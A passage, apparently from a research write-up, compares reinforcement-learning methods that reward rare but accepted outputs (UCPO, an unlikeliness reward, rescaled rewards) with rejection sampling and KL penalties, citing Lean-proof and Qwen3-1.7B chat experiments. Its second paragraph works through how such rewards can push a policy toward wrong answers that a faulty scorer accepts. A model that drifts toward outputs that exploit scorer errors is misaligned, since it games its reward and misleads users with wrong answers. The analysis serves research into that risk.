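The last two methods adjust the size of the reward, but rejection-sampling fine-tuning mostly ignores that size. Filtering at a reward threshold of 0.5 would keep the same correct proofs with or without the unlikeliness reward. Best-of-n, by contrast, would always keep the least likely correct proof, however small the bonus. Training on failed samples and looser clipping are also reinforcement learning techniques.

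UCPO, the unlikeliness reward and rescaled rewards all favour rare outputs that the scorer accepts, which is risky if the scorer makes mistakes. Suppose a question has three right answers, and the scorer also accepts 100 wrong ones. If training succeeded in making all the accepted answers equally likely, a policy that had given right answers 99% of the time would give them only 3% of the time. An ordinary KL penalty would leave them at 99%, because all the accepted answers have the same reward.

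The experiments with UCPO and the unlikeliness reward used automatic checkers, and Lean's is exact. GX-Chen and colleagues tested rescaled rewards with a learned reward model, on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the answers 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL, compared with 1.28 for the same algorithm without rescaling. The rarer answers therefore had some value there, but the variety was modest. The number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.9 to 4.1 with reverse KL and 4.6 with forward KL, while diversity in meaning stayed about the same and remained below the untrained model's.
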